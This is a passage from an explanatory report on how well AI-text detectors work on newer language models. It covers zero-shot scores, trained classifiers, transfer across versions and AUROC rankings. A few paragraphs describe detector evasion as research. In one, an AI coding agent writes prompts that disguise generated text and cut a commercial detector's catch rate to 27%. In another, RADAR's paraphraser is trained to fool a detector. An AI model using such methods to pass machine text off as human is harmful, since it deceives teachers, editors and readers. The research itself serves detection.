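| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 49% | – | – | – | 94% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11% | – | – | – | 80% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5% | – | – | – | 62% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 6% | – | – | – | 81% | – |

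The share of academic texts that Binoculars caught fell from 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero for the three later OpenAI models. AUROC reflected this weakness much less clearly. On GPT-4o's news articles, AUROC was 0.97 even though the detector caught only 1% of them, so a small group of human articles must have received more AI-like scores than nearly all of GPT-4o's.

The decline is uneven. Binoculars detected more of Claude Sonnet 4's stories than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and its AUROC on academic texts was higher for GPT-4.1 than for the older GPT-4o. Sampling error may explain some of this. For o4-mini and the Anthropic models, David used 800 texts per domain, half of them human, and set some aside to choose thresholds. At most four human texts can therefore lie above a 1% false-positive threshold. The GPT-4o sample had about 4,000 texts per domain, so the drop from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o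 is much more reliable than the differences between the later models.

The newest of these generators is now more than a year and a half old. The table shows the decline up to mid-2025 but does not directly measure how well detectors work on the models people use today.

### What the tests establish about the cause

The collections of human text, the prompts and the detector stayed the same while the generators changed, so the fall in David's results must come mostly from the machine texts. David's thesis offers two possible explanations but tests neither. Newer models may write text whose statistics are closer to human writing, and Binoculars may do well on GPT-3.5 partly because GPT-3.5 resembles the Falcon models that do the scoring.

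Newer machine texts still differ clearly from human writing. When David trained a RoBERTa detector on texts from each generator, it caught at least 95% of that generator's texts in every domain at the same 1% false positive rate, though such detectors transfer less well to texts from other models. At most, the difference has become smaller in the statistic that Binoculars calculates.

A mismatch with Falcon is more plausible, and it would be easy to test by replacing Falcon with newer scoring models. David adapted the Binoculars software to use pairs of models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, but the thesis gives no results for those pairs. Other tests suggest that a newer scoring model isn't enough. Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, from 2025, as their main scoring model, and Binoculars reached an average AUROC of 0.732 on EvoBench, a benchmark that covers six families of generators,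 and 0.719 on RAID. Without Falcon's results on the same texts, we can't tell whether the newer model helped, but these scores are low for a method that reached 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In the same tests, the average log probability had an AUROC of 0.820, higher than Binoculars' 0.781. This is surprising because Binoculars, the newer method, is supposed to improve on the average log probability by allowing for how predictable the context is. Part of the explanation may be how chat models write. When Bao and colleagues counted high entropy as a sign of machine writing, its average AUROC was 0.50 on five older generators, 0.27 on ChatGPT and 0.38 on GPT-4. The AUROCs below 0.5 mean that the scoring model's predictions were usually more certain for the chat models' texts than for human ones.

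When a passage makes its own continuation easy to predict, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars count high token probabilities as weaker evidence of machine generation. This correction is useful when the subject makes the passage predictable, as in a weather forecast, but it removes some of the evidence when the predictability comes from the generator's style. No experiment in these papers isolates this effect, and Fast-DetectGPT still came first on ChatGPT in Bao and colleagues' tests, so the correction probably explains only part of the later losses.

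Another likely cause, supported by experiments, is that the detector never sees the prompt the generator was responding to. Wang and colleagues found that adding an instruction was enough to make Fast-DetectGPT much worse. Jiang and colleagues placed one generic instruction, to make the text more formal and professional, in front of every text and measured how much it changed the text's probability. With scoring models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Falcon families, that change separated human and machine texts better than the plain log probability did.

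The missing prompt alone can't explain why GPT-4o was harder to detect than GPT-3.5 Turbo, since David gave both models the same kind of instruction. It could explain the difference if newer models adapt their wording more closely to the prompt, but none of these papers measures that.

### Recovering the signal with the same scoring model

If Falcon were simply too old to recognise recent machine text, no statistic based on Falcon's probabilities would work well. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues published one that does. Their method, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), calculates each token's probability twice with the same model. The first calculation uses all the earlier text, and the second uses only the token immediately before. The difference between the two log probabilities measures how much the earlier text helped to predict the token:

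gain = log p(token | all earlier tokens) − log p(token | previous token only)

Some gain is normal, since context helps predict almost anything. CPD therefore subtracts the expected gain at that position, which is the average gain of all the candidates, weighted by the probabilities the scoring model gives them with the full text. It adds up these differences over the passage and divides the total by their expected standard deviation.

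For example, suppose "pepper" has a probability of 0.8 after "add salt and" but only 0.01 after "and" alone. Its gain is log(0.8/0.01), or 4.38. The other candidates, "stir" and "oil", each have a probability of 0.1 after the full text, and 0.01 and 0.02 after "and" alone, so their gains are 2.30 and 1.61. The expected gain is 0.8 × 4.38 + 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 3.90. The gain for "pepper" is about 0.5 above this, and the gain for "stir" is 1.6 below it. A high total means that the words tend to fit what came earlier even better than expected under the scoring model. Tang and colleagues found that machine text has higher totals than human text.

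On GEN, CPD had an AUROC of 0.942 with Falcon-7B as its only scoring model. The average log probability, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.47. At a 5% false positive rate, CPD caught 80% of the machine texts, and the best of the seven older detectors caught 43%. When CPD did not subtract the expected gain, its AUROC was 33 to 36 percentage points lower on the three benchmarks in the study.

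These results suggest that an outdated scoring model isn't the only cause of the losses. Falcon's probabilities still contain strong evidence about recent machine text, but the older formulas fail to extract it. Tang and colleagues chose the length of the short context using a separate part of GEN, which might favour CPD on that benchmark. But CPD also came first on the other two benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.919 on DetectRL-X and 0.983 on HART.

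CPD is too new for other researchers to have tested it widely, and nobody has yet reported results on David's texts. Editing also weakens it. HART includes human drafts that a model edited and machine drafts that a person, a tool or another model made to sound more human. CPD distinguished these two groups with an AUROC of 0.767, against 0.613 for the best older detector.

Other recent methods also measure how a text's probability changes with its context, but they add a trained classifier or trained prompts. SPADE learns one artificial prompt for human text and one for machine text, and compares how well each predicts the passage. *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to invent a title for the text, measures how much that title helps to predict the text, and trains a classifier on the results. Both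 methods did much better than Binoculars in their own tests, but they need labelled examples.

CPD needs none, but it still had difficulty with one generator in GEN, GPT-OSS-20B, catching 37% of its texts at a 5% false positive rate. NTS, an older zero-shot detector that measures how sensitive the scoring model's predictions are to temperature, caught 60%.

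## How trained detectors learn, and why they transfer unevenly to newer models

The RoBERTa detectors that David trained still recognised text from generators that Binoculars largely missed, because a trained detector can use any difference between its human and machine examples, including differences that don't show up in a scoring model's probabilities. But it learns from particular generators, and people soon move on to newer ones.

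### From labelled texts to a score

Training begins with texts labelled as human or machine, which researchers usually assemble as they would for a benchmark. The texts go through an encoder, a language model that analyses text, such as RoBERTa or Microsoft's DeBERTa. The encoder has already learned a great deal about language from a very large collection of text. It turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that reflects the passage's wording, grammar and subject.

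A small classifier converts the vector *h* into a probability that a machine wrote the passage. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, use a standard formula, which in essence is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both, and usually the encoder too, to reduce the loss. The loss is −log p for a machine text and −log(1 − p) for a human one. If *w* · *h* + *b* comes to 3, p is about 0.95. The loss is then only 0.05 if a machine did write the passage, but 3.05 if a person did, so the second case leads to a much larger correction.

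David trained the RoBERTa detectors on five passes through their training texts, then used separate texts to set a threshold with a false positive rate of about 1%. This takes little computing. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained detectors based on DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, in about 20 minutes each on a single graphics processor. Commercial developers train their detectors much more extensively. Pangram's makers trained theirs on millions of texts from dozens of domains, and they repeatedly add examples that are hard for it to classify.

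### Why a detector learns one generator's habits

Because the loss depends only on the training texts, training favours any feature that separates the human texts from the generated ones, whether or not later generators' texts will share it. Ren and colleagues state formally that many classifiers can perfectly separate human texts from one generator's texts, but only some of them also separate human texts from the next generator's. It is impossible to tell from the training data which ones will.

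Generators differ in how they write. *Imitate Before Detect*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, gives "commendable" and "intricate" as examples of words that GPT-4 may favour. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) describes a simple classifier that can tell ChatGPT's text from both LLaMA's and human writing. Changing the prompt altered each model's distinctive traits but did not remove them. The paper also reports traits shared by families of generators, so a detector trained on one model might be expected to work on its successor.

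Trained detectors have had mixed results on generators they did not see in training. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes classifiers tested on models released after the training texts were collected, and the share of machine texts they missed varied widely from model to model. In *Detecting the Machine*, a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers in HC3 had AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.993 on answers to the same kinds of question by five openly available models it had never seen. A DeBERTa detector with the same training scored only 0.499 to 0.607 when the questions came from ELI5. The paper attributes this to the change of domain, but the generator probably mattered too, because a DeBERTa detector trained on HC3 had reached 0.876 on Mistral-7B's ELI5 answers. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) proposes separating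 such effects by changing only the prompt, the generator or the dataset in each test.

The human half of the training set causes a similar problem. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that human writing is too varied for any sample to represent. On one dataset, the average distance between the encoder's vectors was 0.47 for two human texts and 0.30 for two machine texts. They prove that a detector can come close to the lowest possible loss on its training texts and still do far worse on human writing in general.

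Zeng and colleagues' own detector mainly learns what machine text looks like. Training pulls the vectors of machine texts towards a central point, and the detector classifies anything far from that point as human. It had an AUROC of 0.983 on the same dataset, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the machine texts, it also flagged 8.9% of the human ones. This design should make the detector less likely to flag people who write in unusual ways. But texts from a new generator with an unfamiliar style could also land far from the centre and pass as human, although Zeng and colleagues report good results on the unseen generators they tried.

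### Attempts to learn something more general

In *RADAR* (2023), Hu, Chen and Ho trained a detector against a paraphrasing model that learned to evade it. A generator first continued 160,000 web documents from their opening 30 tokens. The paraphraser then rewrote these continuations, and its reward was the probability the detector gave to the paraphrase being human. The two models trained in alternation, with the detector learning from the human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrases. Averaged over eight generators and four datasets, RADAR's AUROC was 0.856 on unaltered machine text, below log-rank's 0.904. When GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the machine text, RADAR's AUROC was 0.857, while the best of the other detectors reached 0.651.

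RADAR's transfer to other generators depended heavily on the one it learned from. On LLaMA's texts, a detector trained on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned on conversations, reached 95% of the AUROC of a detector trained on LLaMA itself. On Vicuna's texts, the detector trained on LLaMA reached 68% of the AUROC of the one trained on Vicuna. Hu and colleagues also tested their eight detectors on GPT-4's texts, and three had AUROCs above 0.8. The one trained on Camel-5B, a small model, reached 0.915, although it had transferred worst of the eight when tested on unaltered texts from the original generators. How well a detector transferred among the original generators was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on GPT-4.

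ImBD, the method of Chen and colleagues, combines training with a zero-shot formula. It uses Fast-DetectGPT's score but first tunes the scoring model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, to prefer machine style. The training set has only 500 pairs, each with a human text from before 2019 and the same text after GPT-3.5 polished it. Both versions have the same subject, so the scoring model mostly learns about style. Tuning maximises

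log σ( r(polished) − r(original) ), where r(text) = β × log( p(text) / p₀(text) )

Here p is the probability under the tuned model, p₀ is the probability before tuning, σ is the same logistic function that the classifier uses, and β is a constant. After less than four minutes of tuning, ImBD had an AUROC of 0.945 on texts polished by GPT-3.5, compared with 0.793 for Fast-DetectGPT. On texts polished by GPT-4o, which was not used in training, ImBD scored 0.890 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.693. What ImBD learned from GPT-3.5 therefore partly transferred to GPT-4o, but less so on medical answers, where its AUROC fell from 0.863 for GPT-3.5 to 0.774 for GPT-4o.

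Dai, Jiang and Deng (2026) extend the idea in *HLPD* by tuning the scoring model towards human writing instead, and report higher AUROCs than ImBD's. In *Multi-level Style Preference Optimization*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach up to 0.821 on texts that a model rewrote, about 0.11 more than ImBD. ImBD therefore scored about 0.71, compared with an average of 0.874 on rewritten news in its own paper. The texts and generators differ between the two papers, so the drop doesn't prove that ImBD works less well on newer models, but its original score clearly didn't carry over to the later test.

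An encoder processes a text in a stack of layers, and trained detectors normally use the vector from the last layer, which mostly reflects the text's meaning. A classifier fitted to that vector can easily learn to recognise the subjects in its training set. Text Fluoroscopy (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead converts each layer's vector into a prediction over the vocabulary and fits the classifier to the layer whose prediction differs most from those of the first and last layers, on the theory that middle layers contain more information about how a text is written. The choice of layer doesn't depend on any generator, but the classifier still has to learn from labelled texts by particular generators.

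### Training on one version and testing on another

David's thesis measures transfer within a model family most directly, because the prompts and the sources of human text stay the same. David trained a RoBERTa detector on each generator's texts and tested it on texts from every model in the same family. The tables show the percentage of machine texts detected at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over ten training runs.

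| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97 | 92 | 57 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 98 | 81 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 80 | 96 | 75 |
| o4-mini | 56 | 76 | 96 | 98 |

| Trained on | Tested on Claude 3 Opus | Tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tested on Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
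| Claude 3 Opus | 85 | 69 | 55 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 91 | 79 | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 81 | 89 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48 | 87 | 92 | 96 |

The detector trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked well on GPT-4o but caught only 22% of o4-mini's texts. The one trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's texts. David concludes that detectors trained on older models often fail badly on newer ones, while those trained on newer models transfer moderately well to older ones.

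The OpenAI results support this mainly because of o4-mini. Averaged over the six pairings in each direction, detectors trained on the older model caught 63% of the newer model's texts, while detectors trained on the newer model caught 77% of the older model's. Without o4-mini, the averages are 77% and 78%. OpenAI released o4-mini in the same month as GPT-4.1, so its age can't explain the gap. It is the only reasoning model in the group, which may be why detectors trained on the other models had trouble recognising its texts.

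In the Anthropic family, the pattern reverses slightly, with a transfer rate of 72% from older to newer models and 68% from newer to older. Claude 3 Opus accounts for most of the failures. The detector trained on Opus texts caught 55% to 69% of the Sonnet models' texts, and detectors trained on the Sonnet models caught 43% to 58% of Opus texts. Among the three Sonnet models, every transfer rate was at least 79%. Opus was the oldest model and also came from a different product line, so the thesis's results don't show whether age or product line explains the failures.

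Distance between versions seems to matter more than direction. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise found substantial transfer among several GPT models on essays. But some of the smaller gaps in David's tables could be noise, because the samples for o4-mini and the Anthropic models were small.

### Detectors trained on several generators

An obvious remedy is to train one detector on all the generators. David calls such detectors "universal" and trained one on the four OpenAI models, one on the four Anthropic models and one on all eight. The detectors use DeBERTa and go through a second round of training that concentrates on the hardest cases, which are human texts that look machine-written and machine texts that look human.

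David also designed their scores to give very few false positives. The detector splits a document into overlapping passages and compares each one with a large collection of human passages of similar length. For each passage, it finds the share of human passages that look at least as machine-like, and it scores the document by the smallest share. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the score is −log₁₀(0.0001), or 4. Only human texts determine the threshold, so David could set it with millions of documents.

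The table gives the average of three training runs for each generator, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Generator | Caught at 0.1% FPR, trained on one family | Caught at 0.1% FPR, trained on both | FPR when catching 90%, trained on one family | FPR when catching 90%, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% (11–68) | 36% (5–88) | 1.16% | 0.59% |
| GPT-4o | 73% (58–95) | 38% (8–90) | 0.23% | 0.53% |
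| GPT-4.1 | 43% (27–69) | 33% (3–78) | 0.73% | 0.55% |
| o4-mini | 51% (36–67) | 30% (4–67) | 0.43% | 0.60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% (42–58) | 36% (7–80) | 0.53% | 0.58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% (37–91) | 35% (8–82) | 0.41% | 0.61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% (22–74) | 36% (18–70) | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% (25–77) | 37% (15–79) | 0.36% | 0.52% |

The universal detectors cover different generators much more evenly. The RoBERTa detector trained only on GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 22% of o4-mini's texts at a 1% false positive rate, while the universal ones could catch 90% of any generator's texts at an average false positive rate of 1.16% or less. Part of that gain may come from the different encoder and the extra training. David also used the machine texts to find the thresholds that gave 90% detection, which an operator facing unknown text couldn't do.

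At a 0.1% false positive rate, adding the second family lowered the average detection rate for seven of the eight generators. David suggests that more varied training data introduces conflicting signals, but the runs differ so much that this conclusion is shaky. For every generator, the best of the two-family detector's three runs caught at least 66% of the texts, while the other two each caught at most 21%. On four generators, its best run caught more texts than the one-family detector's best run.

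The runs differ only in their random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as how the software divides the texts. David blames small training sets, short texts and a complicated second round of training whose settings were never fully tuned. A paper that trained the two-family detector once and tested it on GPT-4o could have reported a detection rate of 8% or 90%, depending on the seed.

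All eight generators in these tests also supplied training texts, so the results don't measure how well the detectors would do on text from a model that wasn't in the training data.

### Human writing changes too

Researchers can generate more machine text whenever a new model appears, but verified human text mostly dates from before 2022 and becomes less like current writing every year.

Ren and colleagues had no recent writing verified as human to measure the effect on, so they simulated it with older texts. They pretended that language models had become widespread after 2010 and trained a DistilBERT detector on abstracts from that year and machine rewrites of them. They then tested it on abstracts from each year up to 2020, all written before ChatGPT was released.

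The detector's false positive rate rose from 14.1% on the 2010 abstracts to 26.6% on those from 2020. These rates are high partly because the detector judged one sentence at a time and used a fixed threshold of 0.5. The increase matters more than the level, since only the human writing had changed. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written had the same weakness. Trained on 2010 data, it estimated that machines had written 2.3% of the sentences in human abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% of the sentences in those from 2020.

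This drift may already be distorting estimates of how much scientists use language models. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on 2020 data and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary detectors measured an increase in machine-written text more than three times as large as their adapted detector did. Pangram's estimate was close to the adapted detector's, so a large commercial training set can probably still compensate for the drift, at least for scientific abstracts.

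### Adapting the detector while it is in use

Test-time adaptation means updating a detector with the unlabelled texts that people submit to it. A single text from a new generator may look human, but many texts from the same generator resemble one another, and a detector can use that resemblance. Ren and colleagues' main method needs labelled examples of only one class. To deal with drift in human writing, they used known machine texts and a batch of unlabelled abstracts from the year in question:

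1. Train a classifier to separate the known machine texts from the unlabelled batch.
2. Estimate what share of the batch is machine-written.
3. Set aside that share of the batch, taking the texts that look most machine-written.
4. Treat the rest as human, retrain the classifier and repeat.

For example, if the estimate for a batch of 1,000 abstracts is 30%, the method sets aside 300 and provisionally counts the other 700 as human. Adapting the detector to each year's abstracts almost eliminated the drift, with a false positive rate of 9.8% in 2010 and 10.2% in 2020. A version that also learned from the labelled 2010 human texts drifted more, and its false positive rate rose from 8.9% to 14.1% over the same period. The first version, however, was worse at catching machine text.

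Adaptation also helped with new generators. For this test, Ren and colleagues gave the method known human texts and an unlabelled batch in which it had to find the machine-written ones. Without adaptation, a detector trained on Llama 3.3 70B caught 55% of GPT-OSS-120B's sentences, while detectors nearly always caught over 89% of sentences from the generator they had trained on. The adapted detectors came close to that level or passed it, even when the batch contained fairly little of the new generator's text.

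### Retraining for each release, or adapting

Retraining also works, but it takes time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of its abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written, though its results on older models had been nearly perfect. A new version released in May did much better. Before that update, Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues can't explain the difference, though their prompts or the length of their texts may have contributed. If their figure is right, teachers and editors using Pangram had a detector that missed most of GPT-5.4's abstracts for about two months.

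The delay matters more when someone is trying to evade detection. Ren and colleagues had an AI coding agent write prompts to disguise GPT-OSS-120B's text, which cut Pangram's detection rate from 96% to 27%. They then retrained their own detector on the disguised texts and had the agent attack it again. After three rounds, the retrained detector caught 49% of the latest texts and the adapted detector caught 99%.

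Adaptation needs a batch containing enough similar machine texts, so it suits a service that receives thousands of texts, but a teacher with one suspicious essay can't use it directly. The verdict on an essay could also change with the other texts in the batch, which would be hard to defend to an accused student. Because the detector keeps changing, a benchmark can't give it a lasting AUROC. Most of the evidence comes from scientific abstracts, with similar results on RAID, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at the false positive rates below 1% that disciplinary cases require. Ren and colleagues expect the best detectors to combine extensive labelled training with adaptation.

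Both remedies work only if human and machine writing remain different. The average of a detector's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on machine texts can be at most (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. TV is 0 when they are statistically identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.5, the limit is 75%. This limit doesn't seem to constrain detectors much yet, since Ren and colleagues could separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly whenever the training texts matched the test texts.

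For now, retraining on each release is a reasonable way to keep up with new generators, since developers can produce labelled texts as soon as they have access to a model. Retraining helps much less with changes in human writing. Ren and colleagues asked prominent detection companies how they would obtain recent human text, and the only solution they heard was to pay people to write it and make sure they didn't use a language model. This sample would be imperfect, because people paid to write for a detector probably write differently from students, reporters and scientists.

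## Comparing AUROC across generators and domains

Detectors can rank differently from one column of a results table to the next, and even between two papers whose columns have the same label. The best-known tables, in the DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT papers, date from 2023 and include no generator newer than GPT-4, so they are little help in choosing a detector today. They are still useful for studying how rankings change, because they cover many of the same detectors on older and newer generators.

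### DetectGPT's lead in 2023

Mitchell and colleagues compared DetectGPT with four older zero-shot scores on five openly available generators, each scoring its own texts. The generators ranged from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Log-rank was the best of the older scores for every generator.

| Domain and detector | GPT-2 | OPT-2.7B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
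|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| News: log-rank | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia: DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia: log-rank | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Stories: DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Stories: log-rank | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 pairings of generator and dataset, losing only on GPT-NeoX's stories. But on Wikipedia passages (the SQuAD dataset), its AUROC fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX, which means it went from ranking about one in a hundred pairs of human and AI texts in the wrong order to about one in five. It stayed first there only because log-rank got worse too.

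Later that year, Bao and colleagues reran DetectGPT on the same generators and datasets. Its average AUROC was again about 0.95, but newer detectors now ranked first in all 15 pairings. Fast-DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 13 pairings, and Normalized Perturbed Log-Rank (NPR) in the other two. NPR rewrites a text as DetectGPT does, but measures the change in token ranks.

Bao and colleagues also tested some newer open models, again with each generator scoring its own texts. On Wikipedia passages by Llama 13B, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, and Fast-DetectGPT's was 0.87. One possible reason, which Bao and colleagues don't test, is that Llama's training data included Wikipedia while GPT-2's left it out, so the human passages may have been almost as predictable to Llama as its own. Neither chat training nor missing probabilities can explain DetectGPT's low score, because Llama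 13B is not a chat model and DetectGPT had its exact probabilities.

### How similar are two rankings?

Bao and colleagues ran eight zero-shot detectors on the five open generators and then on GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two of the eight are new to this report. LRR divides a text's log probability by its log-rank. DNA-GPT cuts a text in half, has a model continue the first half several times, and compares the continuations with the real second half. The table gives average AUROC, with each detector's rank in brackets.

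| Detector | Five open generators | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 (1) | 0.870 (1) | 0.962 (1) | 0.906 (1) |
| NPR | 0.965 (2) | 0.741 (5) | 0.787 (7) | 0.591 (7) |
| DetectGPT | 0.955 (3) | 0.775 (2) | 0.822 (6) | 0.623 (6) |
| LRR | 0.930 (4) | 0.634 (7) | 0.852 (5) | 0.710 (5) |
| Log-rank | 0.899 (5) | 0.731 (6) | 0.931 (3) | 0.809 (3) |
| Average log probability | 0.868 (6) | 0.749 (3) | 0.936 (2) | 0.821 (2) |
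| DNA-GPT | 0.851 (7) | 0.744 (4) | 0.884 (4) | 0.765 (4) |
| Entropy | 0.505 (8) | 0.411 (8) | 0.266 (8) | 0.379 (8) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of detectors and *d* is the difference between a detector's two ranks. Between the open generators and GPT-4, NPR drops from second to seventh, so its *d* is 5 and its *d*² is 25. In the order of the table, the eight values of *d*² are 0, 25, 9, 1, 4, 16, 9 and 0, which add up to 64. With *n* = 8, the correlation is 1 − 384/504, or 0.24. Two random orders of eight detectors would agree at least this well more than a quarter of the time.

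The correlation of 0.24 is positive only because Fast-DetectGPT stayed first and entropy stayed last. Among the six detectors in between, the correlation is −0.83, so their order nearly reversed. The second-best detector on the open generators was the second-worst on GPT-4.

The eight detectors rank in the same order on ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the rank correlation between the two is 1.0. But seven of the eight AUROCs are lower on GPT-4, by 0.06 for Fast-DetectGPT and by 0.20 for DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's lead over the average log probability also grew from 0.025 to 0.085. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of AUROCs or the gaps between them, so it can be 1.0 even when most of the detectors become much less useful on a new generator.

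### Why the order changed

Newer generators may not be the only reason the rankings changed, because several other things differed between the open-generator tests and the GPT-4 test. The detectors lost access to the generator's probabilities and had to score text with GPT-Neo 2.7B. The generators were now chat models prompted with instructions, and medical answers replaced Wikipedia passages as one of the three domains.

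The change of domain is the easiest explanation to rule out. Both tests include news and stories, and averaging over only those two domains gives the same two rankings and the same correlation of 0.24.

The results on GPT-3 suggest that the detector rankings most likely change because the detectors lose access to the generating model. GPT-3 had no chat training, and Bao and colleagues asked it for plain continuations, but the detectors had to score its texts with GPT-Neo. On news and stories, the detectors' ranking on GPT-3 text has a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking on the open generators and 0.90 with their ranking on GPT-4, so most of the change in ranking happened without chat training. Newness can't be the cause either, because GPT-3 dates from 2020, before every open generator in the main test except GPT-2.

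On GPT-3 text, the ranking of DetectGPT and average log probability changed with the model used for scoring. When GPT-3 scored its own news and stories, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.855 and average log probability had 0.815. When GPT-Neo scored them, DetectGPT had 0.814 and average log probability had 0.840. The first two figures come from Mitchell and colleagues' original tests, and each test used only 150 texts per domain, so the evidence for this change is suggestive, not conclusive. DetectGPT kept its narrow overall lead on GPT-3 only because it did much better on the medical answers, 0.698 to 0.567.

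Chat training, or the instructions that came with it, seems to have widened the gaps between detectors. On news and stories, with GPT-Neo as the scoring model throughout, the average log probability had a higher AUROC than DetectGPT, by 0.03 on GPT-3, 0.10 on ChatGPT and 0.23 on GPT-4. Bao and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and training on human feedback push a model towards high-probability tokens. That would help the simplest detectors most, and the average log probability gained far more than DetectGPT between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This shift towards high-probability tokens doesn't explain why nearly every score fell from ChatGPT to GPT-4.

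The correlations are fragile. Over all three domains, the detectors' ranking on GPT-3 has a correlation of 0.55 with their ranking on the open generators and 0.60 with their ranking on GPT-4, which would suggest that access and chat training mattered about equally. But five of the eight detectors have average AUROCs between 0.731 and 0.775 on GPT-3, close enough for sampling error to reorder them, and a single domain can change the correlation by 0.3.

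### One detector in different domains

GPTZero had an AUROC of 0.98 on GPT-4's news articles and 0.83 on its stories. Among the eleven detectors that Bao and colleagues tested, it ranked first on the news, fourth on the stories and second on the medical answers. They suggest that its makers trained it mainly on news. The zero-shot detectors mostly scored higher on stories than on news; Fast-DetectGPT, for example, scored 0.96 on stories and 0.91 on news. How hard a domain is therefore depends on the detector.

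The spread can be much larger. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a toolkit that reimplements 61 detectors, 36 of them for text, and used it to rerun several published comparisons. On texts by Claude 3, RADAR had an AUROC of 0.995 on news, 0.944 on stories and 0.522 on medical answers, for an average of 0.820. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector had almost the same average, 0.812, but scored 0.903, 0.713 and 0.819 on the same three domains. A news editor would therefore be far better off with RADAR, and a medical journal with the RoBERTa detector, despite their similar averages.

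Several features of the texts could produce such differences. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (Doughman, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors are especially likely to misclassify easy-to-read texts and do well on complex ones. That would fit GPTZero's results if Reddit stories are easier to read than BBC reports, but the zero-shot detectors tested alongside GPTZero showed the opposite pattern. Repetition may matter as well. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) tested fifteen versions of six publicly available detection systems and found that the Fast-DetectGPT versions made more mistakes as texts became more repetitive, while most of the other systems made fewer. A domain full of repeated phrases would therefore favour most of those systems over Fast-DetectGPT.

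The human texts alone can account for much of a domain effect. Stowe and Patil also ran the detectors on three collections that contain no machine text. One version of Zippy, a detector based on file compression, correctly identified as human 95% of short stories and 96% of collected posts from X, but only 34% of essays by secondary-school students. At the same settings, no detector in the study, including those Stowe and Patil trained, exceeded 80% accuracy on both the human texts and the machine texts in their main test sets.

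A domain can also look easy because of formatting clues, such as the line breaks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found in scientific abstracts.

### One dataset name, many different tests

Many detection papers have a column for XSum, the collection of BBC articles. The table below shows Fast-DetectGPT's AUROCs from those columns. In every row, the human texts are XSum articles and the generator is GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT.

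| Whose test texts | What the generator did | Who ran the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Wrote an article from the opening of a human one | Bao and colleagues | 0.991 |
| Chen and colleagues | Wrote an article | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 0.991 |
| Chen and colleagues | Expanded a human text | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 0.780 |
| Chen and colleagues | Polished a human text | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 0.731 |
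| Chen and colleagues | Rewrote a human text | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 0.268 |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrote an article from the first sentence of a human one | Wu and colleagues | 0.759 |
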